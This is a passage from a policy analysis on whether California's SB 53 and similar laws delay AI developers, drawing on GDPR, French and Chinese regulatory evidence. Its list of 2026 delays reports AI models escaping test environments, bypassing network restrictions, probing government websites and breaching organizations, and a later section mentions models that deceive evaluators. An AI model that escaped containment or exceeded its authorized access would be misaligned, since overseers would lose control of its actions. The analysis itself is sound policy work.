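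Detecting a delay is harder still, because one must estimate what the score would have been without the law. The simplest way is to extend the 2025 trend for nine months. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the best scores in December 2024, December 2025 and September 2026, the shortfall is:

shortfall = *B* + 0.75 × (*B* − *A*) − *C*

Extending the trend magnifies errors in the first two scores. If each of the three has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the shortfall is:

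√(0.75² + 1.75² + 1²) ≈ 2.15 points

By the usual statistical standard, the shortfall would have to be about twice as large to be distinguishable from chance, or 4.2 points, which is equivalent to a delay of about 100 days. With a standard error of 0.4 points for each score, the smallest detectable delay would be about 41 days.

Both figures are optimistic because they depend on the assumption that only the law could have changed the trend. The best score also rises in jumps. If five record-setting models a year each add 3 points, a reading taken the day before one of these releases will be 3 points lower than one taken the day after. Those 3 points equal 73 days of average progress, so the choice of dates could hide a substantial delay or make it look as if there was one when there wasn't.

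A permanent slowdown of 2 percent would be even harder to see, because it would lower the best score by only 0.3 points after a year.

### Documented delays in 2026

Several American developers suspended models, training or releases in 2026:

- In June, federal export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to AI Central.
- In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED describes this as separate from the Hugging Face attack.
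- In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, as OpenAI (2026) explains in *Path to Astra*. These pauses followed the Hugging Face attack.
- Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic (2026) announced this on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during tests.
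- In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).
- Later that month, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that evaded network restrictions on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.
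- OpenAI also shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

None of the stated causes of these delays is a state frontier AI law. The federal government ordered one of the delays, and the others came from companies' concerns about the safety or security of their own models and testing.

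Companies' explanations may leave out smaller delays, such as three extra days for lawyers to read a system card. OpenAI also had little reason to blame SB 53 in August, when it was asking California to make the law stricter.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused any internal work on the model where that work did not meet strengthened controls. If OpenAI's published framework required those controls, SB 53 also required the company to apply them. OpenAI might have paused the work anyway, in which case the law added no delay. The states' demand that it stop some testing may also have influenced the company, although OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

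Delays like these can be too small to see in the Epoch index. Even if OpenAI's two-week training pause delayed its best model by the full two weeks, that would equal only about 0.6 points. The best score rose faster in 2026 than in 2025, but that doesn't rule out real delays at the leading companies.

They also make it more plausible that a good safety law could save time. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Calvin said the bill would have required companies to take more measures against such losses of control. Neither can show that the bill would have prevented this attack. But if it had, OpenAI might have avoided a training pause of at least two weeks, which would have offset some of any delay the bill caused.

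### A study that could measure the effect better

A better study would compare releases that SB 53 covers with similar releases that it does not. For each model, researchers would record the number of days between the end of training and public release. They would then calculate how much this interval had changed in each group:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

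Suppose the average interval rose from 40 to 45 days for covered models and from 30 to 33 days for uncovered models. The estimated effect of the law would be 5 − 3 = 2 days. The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as a general increase in safety testing.

The best comparison group would probably be smaller models from the same companies. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not need a transparency report, but its developer has the same managers, investors and competitors for both groups. The comparison would miss any delay the law caused to both, for example if a company applied one legal review to all its models. Other companies' models would avoid that problem, but European and Chinese developers have their own regulators, and a developer that distills American models may release later because the American models are late.

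The earlier period in the comparison should end before September 2025, because companies could prepare for SB 53 as soon as Newsom signed it that month. The later period should probably end before the Hugging Face attack, because the pauses that followed mainly affected developers covered by the law. Otherwise, a delay caused by OpenAI's agents might be mistaken for an effect of SB 53.

The greatest limitation is the small number of releases. Five developers releasing six models each would produce about 30 releases in a year. If each group had that many in each period, and the standard deviation of these intervals were 20 days, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 20 days. Detecting a one-week delay with the same reliability would require more than 250 releases per group in each period. Using only the first half of 2026 would leave even fewer releases to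 study.

Companies rarely publish when they finish training a model, but outsiders can measure how soon after launch its system card appears. If xAI and Google now publish cards on launch day, after delays of weeks in 2025, SB 53 probably led them to disclose earlier. A longer interval between their frontier releases, but not between their smaller models, would suggest that earlier disclosure slowed the frontier releases. These comparisons might still miss a delay of a few days.

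Companies' internal records could show even a one-day delay without any statistical comparison. For each frontier release, a developer would record the date its engineers finished and the date its staff completed the last task that SB 53 added. Companies that oppose the law would have reason to exaggerate the legal work, so an auditor would need to check the dates against emails and project logs. The independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this if the state or the developers asked them to.

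## Evidence from other regulations

SB 53's first year provides no good control group, but some other rules applied to some firms and not to otherwise similar ones. Economists call studies that compare such firms quasi-experiments, because nobody assigned the firms to groups at random. Several of these studies found large losses, and opponents of state AI laws often cite them. Whether the results carry over to SB 53 depends on how many firms each rule covered and how large they were, whether its cost was fixed or grew with the business, and whether it required disclosure or prohibited something.

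### French firms near a size threshold

Many French labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Those firms must, for example, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how regulation affects patenting. They followed 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007 that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data.

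Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share that do drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Since that drop could have other causes, the economists also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products changed for reasons outside their control. Among about 20,600 manufacturing exporters, a 10 percent larger market raised patenting by about 1.1 percent. Firms with 45 to 49 employees did not show this increase, and the estimates imply that their patenting fell. These firms seem to have avoided growth that would have taken them to 50 employees.

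To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax on profit at a rate *τ*, which a firm pays on all its business once it has 50 employees. Above the threshold, patenting still rises with firm size, but only 94.9 percent as steeply as among small firms. In their model this ratio equals (1 − *τ*) raised to the power 1/(*η* − 1), where *η* measures how quickly research gets more expensive as a firm does more of it. They take *η* to be 1.5, which gives:

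(1 − *τ*)² = 0.949, so *τ* ≈ 0.026

The rules therefore discourage innovation about as much as a 2.6 percent tax on profit would. The effect is greatest just below the threshold, because one more product would make the firm pay the tax on everything it already sells. With the paper's values, a firm at the threshold has about 14 product lines, so crossing it costs about 37 percent of the new line's profit. The firm's research per product line falls by about 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for a firm well above the threshold.

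The model by Aghion and colleagues implies that labor regulation reduces innovation across France by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss was confined to incremental patents, with no fall in the most novel or most cited ones. Findings on labor law also differ on the direction of the effect, and Aghion and colleagues cite work on American states in which stronger job protection increased innovation.

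A developer with $490 million in revenue might similarly delay a price increase or a product launch to stay under SB 53's $500 million threshold for another year. But the French result is a poor guide to how SB 53 would affect companies far above the threshold. The French estimate treats the burden as proportional to profit, so the burden grows as the firm earns more. SB 53's costs are mostly fixed for each company or model, and they barely change what a company gains by improving its next model. If SB 53 were as burdensome as the French rules, it would cost Alphabet, which made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, about $2.6 billion a year. That is about 160 times the deliberately high estimate of $16 million for a developer that releases six frontier models a year.

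### Apps and investment after the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the regulation took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent.

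Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages unpromising apps also prevents some successful ones. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

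The study's weakness is its control group. The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so the economists had trouble finding apps that it did not affect. They mainly compared the same store before and after the regulation, so anything else that changed in the store in 2018 could account for part of the drop. But a survey of 650 German app developers supports at least some of the effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

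*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, had a better control group. It compared venture capital investment in European technology ventures with investment in American ones between January 2014 and April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, European ventures made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ventures, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The decline was 30.3 percent for ventures up to three years old, and it was larger in the first six months than in the next six. An earlier version of this study supplied the 39.6 percent figure used in the forecast of job losses in Colorado.

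These are relative declines, which can exaggerate the loss if investors move money from one group to the other. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and ten move from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals, 18 percent fewer than the 110 in the United States, although Europe lost only 10 percent of its deals and the total did not change.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that do not, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This comparison removes the effect of changes that affected all European ventures equally, such as a weak economy. In the data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by a relative 19.2 percent. American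 investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone.

Such a shift of money from one country to another would affect a race between them more than a general decline in investment would. But investors who pull money from OpenAI because of SB 53 are unlikely to put it into DeepSeek, because federal rules in force since January 2025 bar Americans from many investments in Chinese AI developers.

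The GDPR also restricted businesses more than SB 53 does. It limited how they could use personal data, which many of them sold or used to target advertisements. Of the surveyed German developers who earned money from advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue. SB 53 requires companies to describe and report on their models but leaves them free to sell the same product to the same customers. INFORMS also lists uncertainty among the likely reasons for the fall in investment, since authorities in different EU countries might enforce the GDPR differently. State AI laws could reduce investment in the same way if California, New York and Illinois came to interpret their similar laws in conflicting ways.

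Even some people who use the GDPR evidence against state AI laws do not apply it to the largest developers. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, cites the lost apps as a warning to the states. But he also proposes requiring the few companies that train the largest models to have safety protocols, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those are SB 53's main duties, although Laye wants them in a federal law that preempts state laws.

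### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The best-known estimate of the block's effect is that Italian programmers' output fell by half. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a study of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France.

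That estimate covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of users who listed an employer or other organization published one. In the first two business days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points among Italians relative to users in the other countries. The difference disappeared after those two days. The study's other measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users who listed no organization.

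A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall effect on output. The margin of error runs from about a 4 percent fall to about a 9 percent rise in the chance that a user produced something on a given day. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting its mistakes. However, users became about a third less likely to close an "issue", which is a bug report or request for a change.

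Programmers could avoid the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and other AI coding tools remained available, so a complete and lasting ban could have a larger effect. But the study has little bearing on SB 53, because it measures what happens to people who lose a tool, and SB 53 does not let California take a model offline. OpenAI's own researchers never lost access to the tool. The 50 percent figure, which some people still cite as the harm done by regulating AI, is a result that its authors have superseded.

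### Studies of AI laws

Research on AI laws themselves has mostly examined how people reacted before the duties applied. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a study published by the International Monetary Fund, examines how share prices moved around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It is an event study, which compares a company's return on the day of the news with the return otherwise expected. Companies that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff had higher returns than others.

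Investors therefore don't seem to have expected the act to hurt the companies most exposed to it. This is one of the few results about firms as large as Google, but the 2021 proposal didn't include the specific duties for general-purpose models that legislators added later. Share prices also measure expected profit, not speed. If investors thought the act would slow everyone but keep out new competitors, shares in established companies could rise even though their products would arrive later.

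A second study, Graham and Nur Akcan's *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (2026), compared AI-enabled healthcare devices before and after the act's announcement. It used six years of data on patents, device approvals and venture funding, and found no statistically significant and sustained change in access to the European market, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The act's duties for such devices had not yet begun, so the result covers only the effect of the announcement. The study also compared Europe only with its own past, so it could have missed an effect if approvals were rising for other reasons.

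The evidence on whether AI laws make companies move is weaker. A February 2026 Northwestern University study, cited by Il Sole 24 Ore, warns that strict compliance requirements "could prompt" European start-ups to move their research to less regulated places. This is a prediction and doesn't show how many companies have left. No study appears to have measured whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act has caused developers to relocate or prevented start-ups from forming.

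*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for references to the AI Act in more than 4.2 million descriptions of models and other projects, a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes. Developers mostly mentioned the act when documenting their own models, while others built compliance tools. This is evidence that open-source developers do some work because of the law, but counting references cannot show whether they released fewer models.

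Uncertainty about future rules could cost large companies more than compliance does. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much companies and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. He argues that AI lowers the return investors demand by offering opportunities for growth but raises it by exposing companies to regulatory uncertainty. As a hypothetical example, if that uncertainty added half a percentage point to the cost of raising $10 billion for data centers, the developer would pay an extra $50 million a year, about three times the high estimate of its compliance costs. However, a clear state law might reduce the uncertainty instead of increasing it.

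### Products released late in Europe

The closest precedents for a delayed frontier model are AI products that American companies released late in the European Union or withheld from it, even though they could afford all the legal work they needed.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Gap | Rule involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 114 days | GDPR |
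| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 days | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 9, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | 81 days | OpenAI did not name one |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 25, 2024 | License excluded EU companies and residents | No release | GDPR |

Apple was the most explicit about its reasons. In June 2024 it announced that it would hold back its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple argued that this requirement could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as an admission that the features would hurt competition. There is good evidence that the law mattered. Europeans could use the same features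 on Macs months earlier if they set the language to American English, and the act's platform rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. But the iPhone release coincided with versions in French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may explain some of the 154-day delay.

In Bard's case, the Irish privacy regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it the data protection information it needed. But Bard had been available since March in Britain, whose privacy law was almost identical to the EU's. So the wording of the GDPR cannot explain the whole delay, and how a particular regulator applied it probably mattered more.

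Meta withheld its image-processing models from Europe, blaming the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. It told Axios that the problem was the GDPR's effect on training with Europeans' data, not the AI Act. In June 2024 it had postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant launched in Europe in March 2025, and Meta began training on Europeans' posts that May.

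In each case, customers outside Europe could already use the product, so the delay held up the European release but did not slow development. Meta is a partial exception because it lost access to European posts as training data for almost a year, which could have made its models worse at European languages. It still continued to train and release models.

None of these delays resulted from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are closer to SB 53 than the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act is. Those duties began on August 2, 2025. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time. The launch suggests that a company can meet documentation duties without delaying a model's release, though it is only one case, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for violations.

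The European cases are less reassuring because a company can avoid an EU rule for a few months by launching everywhere else first, while developers based in California cannot realistically avoid SB 53 that way. If SB 53 did delay a launch by 100 days, the delay would probably apply worldwide.

### What would produce such effects in large developers

The table compares SB 53 with the rules in these studies, and gives the situation under SB 53 that each study most resembles:

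| Rule | Who bears it | Main cost | Type of rule | Closest situation under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Perhaps six very large developers, for the heavier duties | Mostly fixed | Disclosure | |
| French labor rules | All firms with 50 or more employees | Modeled as proportional to profit | Organizational duties | A developer approaching $500 million in revenue |
| GDPR, apps | Developers of millions of apps, many of them small | Fixed work and lost revenue | Limits on the use of data | A start-up considering its first frontier model |
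| GDPR, investment | European technology ventures, especially young ones | Fixed work, lost revenue and uncertainty | Limits on the use of data | A new developer looking for investors |
| Italy's ban | Users of one product | Loss of a tool | Prohibition | None, because California cannot ban a model under SB 53 |
| EU rules, late releases | Some of the world's largest companies | Redesign and the risk of large fines | Limits on data use and product design | A launch that waits for legal review |

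Fixed costs explain most of the difference in how regulation affects small and large firms. A compliance task that costs $100,000 would take a third of the profit of an app company that earns $300,000 a year, and all the profit of one that earns $100,000, which would probably close. For a developer that earns $10 billion, the same task would take 0.001 percent of profit, too little to justify cancelling a model. The app study found large effects because the Play Store contained many apps that were barely worth keeping. Frontier developers spend more than $100 million training a model, and none would do so if the cost of a report could make the model unprofitable.

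A burden that grows with the business would affect large companies too. For example, if the monitoring that OpenAI wants California to require took 3 percent of a developer's computing power (a figure invented for illustration), the burden would grow with every new data center, as the French tax grows with profit.

Large penalties can also cause delays, even if a company never pays them. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, which for Apple was about $39 billion in 2024. If waiting several months lowered the chance of the maximum fine by just one percentage point, the wait was worth $390 million to Apple. Under SB 53, the same reduction in risk is worth $10,000 per violation. A developer that would lose $9 million in revenue for each day it postponed a model would not wait even an hour for that reduction, though it might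 wait to protect its reputation or avoid a separate lawsuit.

Companies have more reason to delay a release when a legal standard is unclear, because more legal work might change their view of whether the product complies. Apple and Google had to satisfy European regulators about how their products worked, and neither could be sure in advance what would be enough. SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable" risks would have been similarly unclear, so delays like those in Europe would have been much more plausible under that bill than under SB 53.

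The app study could become more relevant if cheaper computing let many small companies train models above 10^26 operations. Their success would be as hard to predict as an app's, so a law that discouraged ten of them might prevent one from becoming the next Anthropic. For now, the lighter duties that apply to such companies cost too little to have this effect. A transparency report that takes 100 hours costs about $40,000 at $395 an hour, or 0.03 percent of a $139 million training run. The report would discourage a start-up only if its investors expected the heavier duties to follow soon, or if legislators lowered the revenue threshold.

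## What Chinese rules require of Chinese developers

Chinese developers also face binding AI rules, which are stricter than any American state's in one respect. A company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it can offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public. These rules help show which country's rules delay its developers more, though they are not part of any slowdown that state laws might cause American developers.

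### The rules in order

China has no single AI law. Its regulators write separate rules for particular technologies as they emerge (The Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*). The first took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must file details of the algorithm within 10 working days of launch. The filing includes a security self-assessment that the public cannot see (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Since January 2023, companies that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and those that supply the technology, have also had to file (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

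China's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translation in AGORA, 2023), took effect on August 15, 2023. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", use training data from lawful sources, and stop and report illegal content. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and make the algorithm filing introduced in 2022. A draft of the measures would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version requires providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

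The text of the 2023 measures repeats the earlier filing duty. But *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that in practice the CAC added a second, much harder procedure for generative AI. A company must give officials test accounts before launch, and they may send the model back for several rounds of adjustment. An app that only uses a model that has already passed this filing needs a lighter registration with the local regulator.

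Scholars disagree about whether the harder procedure amounts to a license. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes companies as merely registering their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who compares the process to licensing because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's comparison, since a company cannot launch until it passes, even though it cannot formally fail.

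China has since added rules on labels, penalties and AI companions:

- Since September 1, 2025, a mandatory standard has set formats for visible labels on AI-generated content and for hidden labels in its metadata, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance guides.
- The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains provisions on AI and allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The law applies to network operators in general, and its article on AI mainly commits the state to supporting research and improving oversight.
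- The rules on human-like interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. They require separate modes for different age groups and parental consent for children under 14, and they prohibit virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The companion rules have already affected products. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents as the July deadline approached, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

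### The test a chatbot has to pass

A national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 describes what developers should test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction lists supporting the filing process as one of its purposes, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

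The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, such as inciting separatism or spreading obscenity, and nine are forms of discrimination. Another five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A developer must write banks of questions about these risks and test the model on a random sample:

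| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model could therefore give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the first test. A model that refused every sensitive question would fail the last test, because the test's question bank must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

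Other parts of the standard affect training. A developer must sample each source of data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It should also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. Some companies seem to do much more than the minimum. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a Wall Street Journal report of test banks with 20,000 to 70,000 questions. CSET considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry.

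The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape its developer's control, which are the dangers SB 53 addresses. A question about anthrax could come up under promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the test would measure whether the model gives an acceptable answer, not how much it could help someone who got around its safeguards.

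### How long approval takes

The CAC does not appear to publish approval times, so the available figures are estimates by analysts and by companies that sell help with filing. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, puts the usual time at two to five months. A vendor told ChinaTalk that it needed 15 working days to write the documents and that the review would then take about four months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) gives three to six months. For the older algorithm filing, AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives up to 40 working days. Vendors have some reason to make the process sound difficult, but their estimates are close to Qian's.

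If officials reject an application, the company may have to start again, and ChinaTalk estimates that the whole process could then take up to a year. Nobody knows how often this happens because the government publishes only successful filings. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had passed. But Bit Wise points out that 60 of those models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

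The number of approved services is easier to find. The table combines totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026):

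| Date | Services that completed the full filing | Apps that completed the lighter registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Officials approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month, up from 37 a month in 2025. The review delays individual products but does not prevent rapid growth in their number. One company can file several services, and many services can use the same model, so the totals don't measure the number of companies or models.

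Developers rarely file again when they update a model, which matters more for the AI race. According to Qian, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. The CAC's notice supports her account, because it mentions only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, and Chinese companies release far more new versions than that in two months. The testing standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, but companies conduct this assessment themselves.

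The months of review therefore mostly delay a company's first public product. DeepSeek and Alibaba have already been through the process, so their next models probably won't have to wait for it. ChinaTalk points out that a student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba. SB 53, by contrast, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers and none on most start-ups.

Filing is also cheap, and some companies make money from it. Vendors quoted ChinaTalk prices of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000) to handle the paperwork. Dozens of cities pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for a successful filing, according to Qian. A company that paid a vendor 80,000 yuan and received the smallest of these rewards would gain 420,000 yuan, before staff costs. Many of the reward programs have further conditions, such as a minimum model size or local incorporation, and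 none of them reduces the months a company spends waiting.

### One launch in each country

In a hypothetical case, a new company in Shanghai and a large developer in San Francisco both finish a chatbot on March 1. Each trained its model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and neither chatbot has serious faults.

The Shanghai company spends 15 working days preparing its documents and submits them around March 22. It could have drafted some of them earlier, but Qian notes that a company must fully develop a model before submitting it for review, so the review cannot overlap with the engineering. Officials log in to their test accounts, ask questions and perhaps request changes. If the review takes two to five months, the chatbot launches between late May and late August.

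The San Francisco developer has already published its frontier AI framework and completed the risk assessments it promised there. If its staff wrote the transparency report while the engineers were finishing the model, the chatbot launches on March 1. If the staff start the report on March 1 and need 12 days, as in the earlier example, the chatbot launches on March 13.

| | Shanghai company | San Francisco developer under SB 53 |
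|---|---|---|
| Work before launch | Filings, security assessment and question-bank tests | Assessments promised in its framework; transparency report |
| Who must approve | The internet regulator | Nobody |
| Wait after the model is finished | About 80 to 175 days | 0 to 12 days |
| What the public sees | The service's name and filing number, with a summary of the model and its limitations | The framework and a report with summaries of catastrophic risks |
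| What officials see | The model, the self-assessment, blocked keywords and test questions | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| Later versions | The company's own assessment, usually without a new filing | A new report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Penalties | Suspension of the service; fines of up to about $1.4 million under the Cybersecurity Law | Up to $1 million per violation |

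For this first launch, the Chinese rules cause a much longer delay. When both companies release a better version in December, the American company may face the longer delay, because it has to write another report while the Shanghai company tests the new version itself and probably launches without waiting for anyone. Even so, at 12 days per release, the American company would need many releases to lose as much time as the Shanghai company lost on its first.

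The maximum fines are similar, but under the Interim Measures, Chinese officials can also suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. They also act against companies that have already launched. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that Shanghai's regulator carried out special enforcement actions on generative AI in late 2025.

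China can enforce its rules against foreign developers more easily than California can. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it. American companies that want Chinese customers therefore go through the same process. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended its AI service in China to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

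### What the Chinese rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They explicitly exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. According to Qian, the registry does not cover internal use, non-public research (including military research) or overseas operations.

Services that a company provides only to its own employees generally fall outside the rules, but officials judge closed services for other businesses case by case, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. Bit Wise reported hearing that officials sometimes count products meant only for businesses as "public".

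A Chinese laboratory could therefore train the country's most capable model, sell access to it abroad and use it internally to build a successor without filing. SB 53, by contrast, also covers internal use. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas while they wait for approval at home. Publishing a model's weights also seems to fall outside the Chinese measures, which regulate services and do not mention weights.

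Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges that China's rules probably lengthen development and deployment times, but only for developers of public-facing products, and that they are unlikely to hold back frontier research. This distinction is less clear in practice, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all develop frontier models and also offer chatbots to the public. They therefore have to filter the training data for those chatbots and adjust the models to pass the tests. That work takes engineers' time, though no one appears to have measured how much.

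China has started to address more extreme dangers, but mostly without binding rules. In September 2026 it published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission. The framework imposes no duties linked to a model's capabilities, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In June and July 2026, a government-affiliated institute invited companies to register for safety evaluations, with certificates and published results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but in June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

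### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis searched for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results available at or before launch, Baptista reported for Reuters in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

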